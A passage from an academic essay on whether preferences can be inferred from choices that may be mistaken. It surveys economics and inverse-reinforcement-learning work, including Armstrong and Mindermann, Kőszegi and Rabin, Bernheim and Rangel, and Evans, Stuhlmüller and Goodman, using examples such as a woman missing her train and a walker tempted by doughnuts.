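Armstrong and Mindermann reply by restricting which languages count. They call a language *c*-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or reversing both its signs, never adds more than *c* to its length. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most *c* longer than the simplest explanation. Ordinary programming languages should pass with a small *c*, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than one loop and a comparison. How small *c* must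 be is a matter of judgement, and nobody has solved the old problem of what makes a language reasonable. But the critic's language works only because reversing two signs in it takes millions of characters. By building the answer about what people want into the language, she has made a normative assumption.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help much either. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check every action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid these checks if planners are allowed to read the program that computes the rewards.

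Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a version of the argument in plainer language. One reader objected that they had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves in the gut, and that this one choice was surely enough to reject the theory that they wanted to be stabbed and always do the worst thing. Armstrong agreed that any particular odd theory is easy to exclude, but a great many would remain. He thought that anyone who kept adding examples until only the right theory was left would in effect be writing in the answer by hand.

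The reader had a point, because a few general assumptions might rule out huge numbers of odd theories at once, and Armstrong did not show how many assumptions would be needed. But the sandwich rules out the theory only if we already assume that people don't want to be stabbed.

People routinely make assumptions like this without noticing when they judge what others want and where they have gone wrong. These judgements often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Writing down every such assumption would take far too long, but economists and computer scientists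 have had some success by assuming that people make particular errors. The theorem covers only behaviour, so whether looking inside the brain would settle what someone prefers is a separate question.

### What a perfectly rational chooser can still hide

Armstrong and Mindermann show what goes wrong when the observer drops the assumption of perfect rationality. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) keep the assumption and find that the observer can learn what a person would choose in every situation and still not know which situation she is better off in.

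A choice set, or menu, is the set of options someone can choose from. The function *h*(*x* | *X*) measures how well off she is when she picks option *x* from menu *X*. If she is rational, she picks the option with the highest *h*. The theorem is that for any collection of menus, any record of what she would choose from each one, and any menu *Z* in the collection, some *h* makes all her choices rational and makes *Z* the menu that leaves her best off.

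Any *h* that fits her choices still fits them if we add a large number to the value of every option on menu *Z*. Her choice from *Z* stays the same because all its options go up equally, and her choices from other menus don't depend on *Z*. But according to the new *h*, *Z* is the best menu to have. Kőszegi and Rabin write about happiness and well-being, but the reasoning works for any ranking of situations, including a ranking by preference.

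Their starkest example is a woman who eats cake whenever the alternative is a painful early death. Suppose that death with no alternative is worth 3 to her, cake when she could have died is worth 2, and death when she could have had cake is worth 1. She always chooses the cake, as anybody would, but she is best off when she has no way to avoid dying. An observer might try to discover this by letting her choose between two menus, one with only death on it and one with both death and cake. She will choose the menu with cake, because choosing the other would mean dying when she could have had cake, which is worth only 1. The same thing happens however many layers of choice the observer adds, because she dislikes having any way to avoid death.

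Nobody has these preferences, but we know this from common sense and not from her choices, which are all normal. Other cases are harder. Suppose two women give money whenever a collector asks them. For both, giving is worth 6 and refusing is worth 2. If the collector had never come, one of them would get 4, so she is glad of the chance to give. The other would get 8, because she gives only to avoid feeling guilty. They behave identically, so the observer might try to tell them apart by letting them cross the road before the collector reaches them. But if the reluctant woman feels guilty whenever she could have given and didn't, crossing the road is just another way of refusing, so she will stay on her side and give. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that nobody can let her choose whether to have the opportunity to share without giving her that opportunity.

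Choices between menus sometimes reveal more. Someone who asks a friend to hide the candy and leave out only the apples seems to find the candy tempting, and Gul and Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on such choices. The theory assumes that how someone ranks two menus does not depend on which other menus were available. This assumption fails for a person who would be happier with only apples in the house but would feel like a weakling if she got rid of the candy herself. She keeps the candy and eats it, so her choices look the same as those of someone who enjoys candy and feels no temptation.

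The problem also affects research on envy. In experiments, most people would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. They may mind coming out behind more than this choice suggests. They might be happier if somebody simply gave them both $10, but refuse to choose that outcome because they would feel worse about taking $15 from a stranger to spare their own pride. A survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues fits this explanation. For a given payment to themselves, people reported less satisfaction with dispute settlements that gave the other side more. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that researchers have no good reason to trust the choices over the survey when the question is about well-being, though they don't claim that the survey is right and the experiments are wrong.

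Economists usually avoid these difficulties by assuming menu independence, which means that an outcome is worth the same whichever menu it comes from, so that *h*(*x* | *X*) = *h*(*x* | *Y*). This assumption is separate from rationality. It lets the observer infer that the woman is better off with cake available. Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumption is often reasonable and worry little about most of the conclusions economists have drawn with it. But they object that economists tend to present those conclusions as if they followed from choices and rationality alone.

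In a shorter paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin show that an observer can always explain a mistake away. Suppose a gambler sees a coin land heads three times and then accepts worse stakes to bet on tails. She seems to think, mistakenly, that tails is due. But an economist who insists on perfect rationality can suppose that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads. Depending on what else he assumes about her well-being, his theory can agree with the mistake theory about when she is worse off or imply the opposite. Kőszegi and Rabin think the mistake theory is better economics because it predicts what she will do with other coins and other bets. Most people would agree, but her choices alone don't require that conclusion. Measuring her happiness couldn't show directly that she would have been happier with the other bet from the same menu either, because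 she never took it.

### Three ways a preference goes unfulfilled

The argument so far has mostly been about mistakes, but niplav's claim is about unfulfilled preferences, which also have other causes.

Constraints are one reason a perfectly rational person can have unfulfilled preferences. Such a person takes the best option available, but may prefer one that isn't. If the railway is closed, the woman won't be on the train whichever way she turns, though she can be perfectly rational and still want to be on it.

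An observer can sometimes detect an unfulfilled preference from choices alone. The shopper who passed the consistency test showed in week one that she strictly preferred 8 coffees and 6 cakes to 9 coffees and 2 cakes. In week two the first bundle cost more than she had, so she settled for the second. An observer who assumes that she is perfectly rational and that her tastes haven't changed can conclude that she would rather have had the first bundle in week two. Assuming perfect rationality helps reveal the unfulfilled preference here, because without it the observer could not have inferred her ranking of the bundles from her choice in week one.

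This matters a lot for preference utilitarians. But poverty, illness and other people's decisions presumably leave far more preferences unfulfilled than absent-mindedness does, and many economists who assume that everyone is perfectly rational have still recommended giving poor people money.

Bad luck and false beliefs can also leave preferences unfulfilled. Even if the woman turns left, as she should, the train may break down before it reaches her station. Similarly, someone who pays £1 for a one-in-ten chance of £50 and wins nothing may have made a good bet, but an observer who knows that she likes money also knows that she would rather have won.

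Whether acting on a false belief counts as irrational depends on the definition of rationality. Suppose a prankster has turned the sign round, and the woman goes right because she thinks the station is that way. Most economists would call her rational, because she did what was best given what she believed. By that standard, an observer who knows what she believes can see that she is rational and that her preference went unfulfilled. But if perfect rationality means always taking the option that in fact serves her best, then assuming she is perfectly rational rules out this case, because going left would have served her better. Armstrong and Mindermann use this stricter standard and count false beliefs as one way people fall short of rationality.

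The last reason is a mistake in the ordinary sense. The woman knows where the station is, but she is thinking about something else and walks to the park. This is the case that perfect rationality rules out on either standard.

Regret in the planner model is therefore a poor measure of whether someone got what she wanted. It compares, in advance, the expected reward of her policy with that of the best policy available to her. If the line is closed or the train breaks down, her regret can be zero even though she is standing on a platform and wishes she were somewhere else. The woman who eats cake to avoid death also has no regret in this sense, yet she would prefer a different situation.

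The argument supports the claim that an observer who assumes perfect rationality will never find a mistake. The stronger claim, that she can never find an unfulfilled preference, requires assumptions beyond perfect rationality.

### Preferences for doing exactly what one does

To hide the shopper's unfulfilled preference, the observer has to describe what she wants much more finely. Instead of preferring one bundle of coffee and cake to another, she now most wants 8 coffees and 6 cakes in week one, at week one's prices, and 9 coffees and 2 cakes in week two, at week two's prices. The observer then can't infer anything from her week-one purchase about what she would have liked in week two. The general version is the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state. It never gives more than 1, so she always gets the maximum reward and would gain nothing by being richer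 or luckier.

Preferences like these make niplav's strong claim true, but only because step 3 of the argument allows a preference to be about anything. The observer still can't tell from the woman's behaviour whether all is well, because it fits both a preference for doing exactly what she does and endless other preferences under which she is miserable.

Sen (1977) complained in *Rational Fools* that revealed preference turns everyone into a maximiser of her own utility, unless her choices are inconsistent. He thought a person could escape this "enchanted world of definitions" by, for example, choosing *x* over *y* and then promptly choosing *y* over *x*.

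If the observer can describe options as finely as they like, even that escape disappears. The philosopher John Broome called this the emptiness problem. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains it with Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options fits them.

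Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore counts these as two different options. His choices among the resulting four options fit a ranking, from most to least preferred: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. Anyone can remove any cycle in this way. The shopper who failed GARP could insist that cake in week two is a different thing from cake in week one.

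Some detailed descriptions of the options are accurate, so banning them all would be a mistake. In an example from Sen, a guest chooses one of two desserts, and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes a small apple over a big one, because leaving her host the small one would be rude. Her choices form a cycle only if we ignore manners, so an accurate account of what she wants has to include them.

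Broome suggested two rules for deciding which differences between outcomes count. One treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference could justify a preference. Under either rule, a shopper cannot defend seemingly inconsistent choices by pointing out that one cake has a later date, unless the date gives her some reason to care. Menu independence is a stricter restriction of the same kind, because it would stop Maurice from distinguishing his two ways of staying at home even if he had good reason to.

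With a restriction like this, an observer can again see the preferences of a shopper who can't afford what she wants, and people can fail the consistency test. The restriction can also expose a mistake. Suppose the woman's train ticket cost £20, and the observer assumes that she cares only about where she ends up and how much money she has left. Let being on the train be worth *t* pounds to her and being in the park *k* pounds. If she had skipped the ticket and gone to the park, she would have had *k*. If she had bought it and gone left, she would have had *t* − 20. She bought it and went right, which left her with *k* − 20. Her regret is the larger of *t* − *k* and 20, so it is at least £20 whatever she wanted.

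If the woman's tastes stayed the same and she learned nothing new between buying the ticket and reaching the corner, no preference of the permitted kind makes her perfectly rational. The observer can therefore tell that the woman made a mistake without knowing what she wanted, but can't tell whether the mistake was the ticket or the turn. If the woman wanted the train, she should have gone left, and if she wanted the park, she should have kept her £20. Restricting what preferences can be about rules out some explanations of her choices, but it doesn't identify the right one.

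The restriction is also an assumption about what people want, and it can be wrong. Some people like to wander, and they care which streets they take. An observer who allows preferences only about destinations would see regret in every detour. Broome's rules avoid this by asking whether a preference would be rational, but then the observer needs a view about which preferences are rational, and she can't get that from watching. Hume would have rejected the question, because he held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome was arguing against Hume's followers, who want to demand consistency from people without judging any single preference. He argued that they can't, because the demand doesn't constrain anyone's choices until somebody rules out some preferences.

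The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend Hume's followers by letting Maurice decide whether the difference between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering counts. It counts if he cares about it, but if he had simply not noticed that his choices went in a circle, they are irrational. To test this, Dreier would have Maurice compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Nobody can offer him that choice, because offering him mountaineering changes what he would be turning down by staying at home.

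Mamou objects that the test can also miss what a person cares about, and imagines a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She cares about the alternative to Rome, so a question about the alternative to staying at home would not reveal her reason. Since she and Maurice make the same choices, an observer would need evidence other than those choices to learn what each of them cares about and decide which descriptions to use.

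## Inferring preferences from choices that may be mistakes

An observer who accepts that people make mistakes cannot separate what a person wants from how she errs using behaviour alone, and has to add an assumption. Sometimes a very mild assumption is enough. Kőszegi and Rabin show this with the example of a woman betting on a fair coin. Here (120, 90) means a bet that pays $120 if the next flip is heads and $90 if it is tails. Before she has seen any flips, she takes (120, 90) over (85, 120), as most people would. After three heads in a row, she takes (85, 120) instead, although it pays $102.50 on average and (120, 90) pays $105. After three tails in a row, she takes (120, 85) over (90, 120).

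The mild assumption is that she likes money equally however the coin lands. Let *u* be the utility of money to her. By switching to (85, 120) after three heads, she gains *u*(120) − *u*(90) if the coin lands tails and loses *u*(120) − *u*(85) if it lands heads. The loss is bigger than the gain, because $85 is less than $90, so the switch makes sense only if she thinks tails is more likely. Her choice after three tails shows that she then expects heads. Psychologists call this mistake the gambler's fallacy.

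Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she chooses a bet that gives her 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails over one that gives her 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. The coin is fair, so her bet gives her 2 apples and 2 oranges on average, and the other would have given her 2.5 of each. The observer knows from the money bets that she expects tails, so she has chosen the bet that gives oranges on the side she thinks more likely. If the observer assumed instead that she understood coins, no ordinary liking for fruit would explain her choice. After three tails, she again accepts one fewer fruit, this time to get the oranges on heads. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples and would pick oranges if no coin were involved, even though her choice gives her fewer of them on average.

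How much more she must like oranges than apples depends on how wrong she is about the coin. Suppose each extra fruit is worth as much to her as the last. If she thinks tails has a probability of two thirds, her choice shows that an orange is worth more than two apples to her. If she thinks it has a probability of 0.6, an orange must be worth more than three and a half apples.

An observer who knows her error can also tell which situations are good for her. After three heads on one coin, she would do better to bet on a fresh coin, even if every losing prize were a dollar lower, because she would then choose the better bet. If she could choose the coin, she might well stay with the old one, since it pays slightly more and she thinks she can predict it.

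*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), a longer paper by the same two economists, generalizes the example into a procedure. The observer assumes just enough about someone's preferences to infer her beliefs from her bets, compares those beliefs with the true probabilities, and then looks for a theory of the error that also explains her behavior in other situations. The procedure works badly when people already have a stake in the outcome they are betting on, like the woman who bet on the weather and would need a taxi if it rained.

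### Rankings that no choice reverses

Observers rarely have a bet that exposes the error so clearly. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a criterion that needs no theory of error. They describe a choice situation by its menu and its ancillary conditions, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. These conditions may affect what someone picks, but an outsider choosing on her behalf would ignore them. Bernheim and Rangel rank *x* above *y* only if she never picks *y* in any situation where *x* is also available.

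Maurice chose home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering and mountaineering over home. If he stays at home when all three are available, he never goes to Rome when he could stay at home, so home ranks above Rome. He also never goes mountaineering when he could go to Rome, so Rome ranks above mountaineering. Home and mountaineering remain unranked because he has picked each when the other was available. Rankings inferred this way can never form a cycle. If home ranked above Rome, Rome above mountaineering and mountaineering above home, he could not pick any of them when offered all three.

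The criterion often leaves many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. The criterion does not rank strawberry jam against nothing in this case, since she may really prefer nothing or may find thirty jams too many to think about.

The criterion leaves even more comparisons undecided when people are impatient. Suppose someone counts today's pleasures in full and all later ones at 95 percent, and chooses again every day. The criterion ranks the better of two treats due in thirty days higher only if it is more than four times as good. This is because she could choose the worse treat even when the better one was available, if she could commit to the worse one now but expected to swap the better one for something more immediate. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion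 may be useful only over short periods for this kind of person.

They also prove that theirs is the most discriminating criterion that never overrules a choice. Never overruling a choice is a drawback for someone looking for unfulfilled preferences, because the criterion can't rank any other option on the menu above the one the person picked. If every choice counts, an observer using it finds no mistakes, just like an observer who assumes perfect rationality.

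Bernheim and Rangel deal with this by letting the observer discard choices in which a person misunderstood her options. They define a mistake as a discarded choice that her other choices contradict. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees no cars and steps into the road. Evidence about attention, memory or brain activity can help the observer decide which choices to discard. The woman who missed her train turns left at the corner when there is a sign and right when she is daydreaming. If both choices count, the criterion does not rank the station against the park. If the observer discards the choice she made while daydreaming, the station ranks higher and the wrong turn was a mistake.

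The normative assumptions are therefore the list of features an outsider should ignore and the list of choices they should discard. Bernheim and Rangel concede that people will make these lists differently, and see it as an advantage that their framework shows where the lists differ.

### Options a shopper overlooks

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes instead that a person has one stable ranking and picks the best of the options she notices. An observer could infer nothing about her ranking from this assumption alone, since the person might have noticed only the option she chose. The paper therefore also assumes that removing an option she has not noticed does not change which others she notices. This holds, for example, for someone who reads only the first page of search results or considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

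This condition implies that if someone picks *x*, but picks something else when *y* is removed from the menu, she prefers *x* to *y*. Removing *y* must have changed what she noticed, so she had noticed *y* and still picked *x*.

They illustrate the rule with a supermarket that can sell four breakfast cereals. A shopper ranks them granola, oats, muesli, bran, from best to worst, but the observer doesn't know this. She visits only the near aisle, which has room for two products. Oats and bran come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop always puts muesli and bran in the near aisle when it has them, and adds granola only if there is space left.

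| In stock | In the near aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Granola, oats, muesli, bran | Muesli, bran | Muesli |
| Granola, oats, muesli | Oats, muesli | Oats |
| Granola, oats | Granola, oats | Granola |
| Oats, bran | Bran | Bran |

She never buys oats when the shop has bran, and she sometimes buys bran when it has oats. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, applied to all her choices, therefore wrongly ranks bran above oats. The attention rule ranks them correctly. When the bran sells out, she switches from muesli to oats, so she prefers muesli to bran. When the muesli sells out too, she switches from oats to granola, so she prefers oats to muesli. She therefore prefers oats to bran.

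Bernheim and Rangel could reply that she misunderstood her options whenever the shop had both oats and bran, so those choices should not count. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework allows for this. But the observer would first have to find out what she had overlooked, and discarding those choices would leave no direct comparison between oats and bran.

The attention rule works only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice, so it reveals nothing about a perfectly consistent shopper, who might have noticed every product or only the one she bought. The rule also assumes that removing an unnoticed product doesn't affect which others she notices, but on a crowded shelf, removing one box may make another easier to see. If the shopper then switches to the newly visible product, the observer wrongly concludes that she had compared her earlier purchase with the missing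 box.

Overlooking an option can be rational, because looking takes time. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give a test for which patterns of apparent mistakes fit a person who gathers information only as long as it is worth the effort. A shopper whose choices pass this test may still buy one cereal when she would have preferred the granola in another aisle, because checking that aisle might have taken more effort than the better breakfast was worth.

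### People whom the default does not move

Most data sets record one choice per person, so nobody can check whether the same person would have chosen differently if the options had been presented differently. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work with whole populations instead. Imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent allow it. When they have to opt out, 65 percent allow it. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

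- The default does not affect what people want, only what they choose.
- Chance decides which customers face which default.
- People who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefer what they choose.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The 40 percent who opt in go against a default of not sharing, so they would also share if sharing were the default. The 35 percent who opt out go against a default of sharing, so they would also refuse if not sharing were the default. Of the 75 percent of customers in these two groups, about 53 percent (40/75) prefer to share their data. The other 25 percent of customers go along with whatever the default is.

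The preferences of that last quarter are still unknown. If all of them would rather keep their data private, 40 percent of all customers prefer sharing, and if none of them would, 65 percent do. To narrow the range, the observer needs another assumption, for example that customers of the same age and education have the same preferences on average whether or not the default affects their choice. Goldin and Reck also suggest looking for something that makes people more careless without changing what they want, such as having to memorise a ten-digit number while they choose.

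The range of 40 to 65 percent depends heavily on the assumption that nobody moves against the default. Some customers might allow the use of their data only when the company has not assumed their consent. If the observer allows for any number of such people, the range widens to between 5 and 100 percent.

Goldin and Reck also applied their method to pension plans, using data on employers who changed the default. A sizable majority of the employees whose choice did not depend on the default preferred to enrol. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years more often preferred to stay out, which makes sense if they had less to gain from the plan.

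The third assumption is the normative one, and it fails when people make the same mistake whatever the default is. Someone who overvalues having money today will refuse to save under both policies, and Goldin and Reck's observer will record a considered preference for spending. Goldin and Reck give a similar example. Their method removes the errors that a change of default exposes, but detecting the others would require different comparisons.

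### Noise and bias

A more common approach gives every option some chance of being picked and gives better options a better chance. In the usual formula, the probability of picking option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*αU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*αU*(*b*)),

where *U* is the person's utility function and the sum runs over every available option *b*. The number *α* measures how reliably she picks well. At zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best option. If the station is worth 1 to the woman at the corner, the park is worth 0 and *α* is 2, she turns left about 88 percent of the time. One right turn then counts as weak evidence that she wants the park, and a long run of left turns soon outweighs it.

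The normative assumption is that *α* is positive. Choices alone can't establish this, because a negative *α* with the sign of every utility reversed would give the same probabilities. The woman's choices at this corner also reveal only the product of *α* and the difference in utility, so she could be a careful person with a slight preference for the train or a careless one who badly wants to catch it.

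The variation may not be error, because she may really want to go to the park on 12 percent of mornings. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, points out that the two explanations predict the same choices at the corner, but different choices if she can select her options in advance. If her right turns are mistakes, having both roads open is worth only 0.88 to her, because that is how often she ends up at the station, and she should be glad if someone closes the road to the park. If her tastes vary, the road to the park is worth keeping open for the mornings when she wants to go there. To use this test, the observer must assume that she correctly predicts how often she will go wrong, and that closing a road does not matter to her in itself.

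Ke also allows people to be more careless in some situations than in others. In one of his examples, a person picks the better of two options worth 0 and 1 nine times out of ten, but the better of two worth 100 and 101 only six times out of ten. The exponential formula cannot fit both figures, because its error rate depends only on the difference in value, which is 1 in both cases.

A more serious weakness of noise models is that many errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A researcher using a noise model would predict her smoking very well and conclude that she likes to smoke.

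Their alternative adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* is how impatient the person is. With *k* at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. But if the $100 is thirty days away and the $110 is thirty-one, they are worth about $3.23 and $3.44 now, so she plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

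Evans and colleagues test the model with a small map of places to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop that was closer. In the model, she preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, works out how likely the observed route is under each combination, and updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.

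In a third case, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. If it didn't allow for impatience, it would infer that the person prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. Of fifty human judges shown the same three trips, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues read this as agreement with the model, but with a margin of 7 points either way, the judges may have been evenly split. People's explanations are better evidence. A group of 120 people who already knew that the walker had favoured the café before rated temptation as the most plausible reason for both Alice's stop and Beth's detour.

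The normative assumption is that the walker's real preferences are the ones without the discounting. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could equally argue the reverse, since a person at the door of the shop appreciates the doughnut properly and a person planning lunch from a distance may think about it too coldly. Agreement with human judges cannot settle this, because the judges may share the assumption. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards for evaluating such models.

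### Reading a utility function off a physical system

All these methods start with a person and a list of her options. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with nothing but matter. His world is a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and any pattern of cells might have preferences. He applies Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

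Here *s* is a physical structure at a particular moment, such as a woman standing at a corner, and *u* is a utility function that gives a number to every possible history of the world. P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would put exactly this structure there. P(*u*), the prior, is how plausible the goal is before anyone examines the structure. P(*s*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dennett predicted behaviour by assuming that a thing pursues suitable goals, and Oesterheld's formula reverses this reasoning to infer goals from the physical structure.

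The formula works quite well for some of the cases about thermostats and stones. Almost any object lets disorder increase, so a designer who wanted disorder would have no special reason to choose this woman, which makes P(*s* | *u*) tiny. Oesterheld hopes that for stones and other meaningless patterns, most of the probability will go to utility functions that give every history the same number, so that these things would count as not caring about anything.

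The prior has to rule out goals tailored to fit the woman's exact behaviour. Suppose a designer who wanted her to catch trains would have a one in a billion chance of building exactly this woman, since many other bodies would do as well and she daydreams. Suppose also that a designer who wanted her to make exactly the movements she makes would have a one in a thousand chance of building her. The evidence then favours the second goal by a million to one, and without a prior against it we would conclude that her preferences are always fulfilled.

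Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions. If every extra binary digit halves a goal's prior probability, about twenty extra digits cancel odds of a million to one in its favour, and a list of all her movements would surely need more than that. But the real odds would be far more extreme, because every error she makes worsens the fit of a short goal. The prior therefore has to set how much unexplained error is acceptable in exchange for a simpler goal.

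Simplicity alone is still not enough to distinguish the woman's preferences from their reverse. Oesterheld avoids that problem by assuming a roughly rational designer, which is the same as assuming a positive *α*. Spelling out this assumption would require a full theory of rational choice, and he notes that philosophers have not agreed on one.

The prior also has to set the scale of the utilities. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, one person's preferences could count twice as much as another's when Oesterheld adds up everybody's utility. He acknowledges that he does not solve this problem. He also warns that the formula cannot be computed, that applying it to the real world would require information about every particle, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

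### When the theory of error is wrong

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit to that now if she could. In labour she asks for them. Perhaps she couldn't imagine beforehand how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or perhaps she wanted a natural birth throughout but lacked the self-control to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Both explanations imply that she made a mistake, but they differ on which choice it was.

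Other evidence can sometimes help decide between such theories. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said what they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Addicts who had just had a dose offered less than those who were craving one, although the future situation was the same for both groups. This suggests that even people with long experience of a craving underestimate it when they don't feel it.

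Smaller errors in the theory can also greatly distort the inferred preferences. Suppose someone takes a reward worth 10 now over another reward in a hundred days. If the observer assumes that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.99, the later reward must be worth less than about 27 to her when she receives it. With a factor of 0.95, it could be worth almost 1,700.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an observer draws false conclusions about the reward function. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the resulting errors, including those caused by assuming the wrong discount rate. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors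 in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences.

Not every small error is so harmful. If the observer gets *α* somewhat wrong in a simple one-off choice, she misjudges how strongly the woman prefers the station to the park, but still ranks them correctly. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), also found that a small bias can produce an arbitrarily large error if it is designed to. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences grows only in proportion to the error in the model. The harm in practice depends on which kind of error people actually make.

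Economists often estimate how much people value a feature by seeing how demand responds when the feature changes, or when people learn more about it. In an experiment reported in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) set the value of each feature of the options himself, so he knew what participants should want. He found that such estimates can be substantially biased, because participants reacted much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a good feature made them give it much more attention, even when they already knew the value and could see that the message was redundant. An observer who assumed that people respond only to new information would have mistaken this attention for a preference.

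However, an observer who understands the error correctly can learn more from it than from a choice made without error. Suppose that when Alice sets out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, and that a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. She heads for the café, so a sixth of its value must be more than a quarter of the doughnut's. At the shop door, with the café still two steps away, she goes in, so a third of the café's value must be less than the doughnut's full value. The café is therefore worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut. A perfectly patient person who walked straight to the café would have shown only that she liked it better. But an observer who thinks Alice is patient will wrongly conclude that she prefers the doughnut.

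Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan found the same pattern in simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021). An irrational person can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one if the observer has the right model of her irrationality. An observer who treated systematic errors as random noise did much worse, and sometimes would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess.

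### The rational agent inside

The economist Robert Sugden thinks much of this work aims to recover preferences that may not exist. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argue that behavioural economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to remove the distortion. But psychologists have no account of how the inner agent would form its preferences, and there might be none left once the psychology is removed.

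Their argument is most persuasive for cases like a cafeteria customer who takes cake on a day when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit on a day when fruit is. He may have made no error of reasoning on either day, although it seems natural to say that the display led him astray on one of them. Even a customer with perfect memory, logic and self-control might fancy cake more when it is in front of him, so correcting his errors would not show which he really prefers.

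Bernheim and Rangel avoid most of this objection. They treat a choice as a guide to welfare because it is a choice, whether or not any objective lies behind it, and they would leave the customer's cake and fruit unranked. Bernheim has since defended this practice of defining welfare directly by choice. The position is consistent, but a preference utilitarian who adopts it can no longer claim to be satisfying a ranking in the customer's mind.

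Goldin and Reck can also accept much of what Sugden says. They note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preferences worth counting can stop at the 53 percent and ignore the rest. Masatlioglu and colleagues cannot accept much of Sugden's view, since they assume a complete ranking from the start. Oesterheld denies that there is a hidden true utility function. In his view there is only the physical structure, and it has no preferences more real than the weighted average of the utility functions that might explain it.

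Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct particular errors without supposing that people have a perfectly rational agent inside them. The example of the woman with the coin supports him, because the observer only had to correct her belief about coins to learn that she likes oranges, and an ordinary person can like oranges while holding a false belief about coins. His reply works less well for Alice, because impatience is not a false belief. Someone still has to decide whether to treat what she wanted when she set out for the café or what she wanted at the shop door as her preference.

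In a 2004 paper, Sugden himself proposed an "opportunity criterion", which judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have consistent preferences. By this criterion, it is good for the cafeteria to offer both cake and fruit. But if the customer has no ranking of the two that is independent of how they are displayed, a preference utilitarian has no grounds for saying that choosing cake left his preference for fruit unfulfilled.

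## Asking people whether their choices were mistakes

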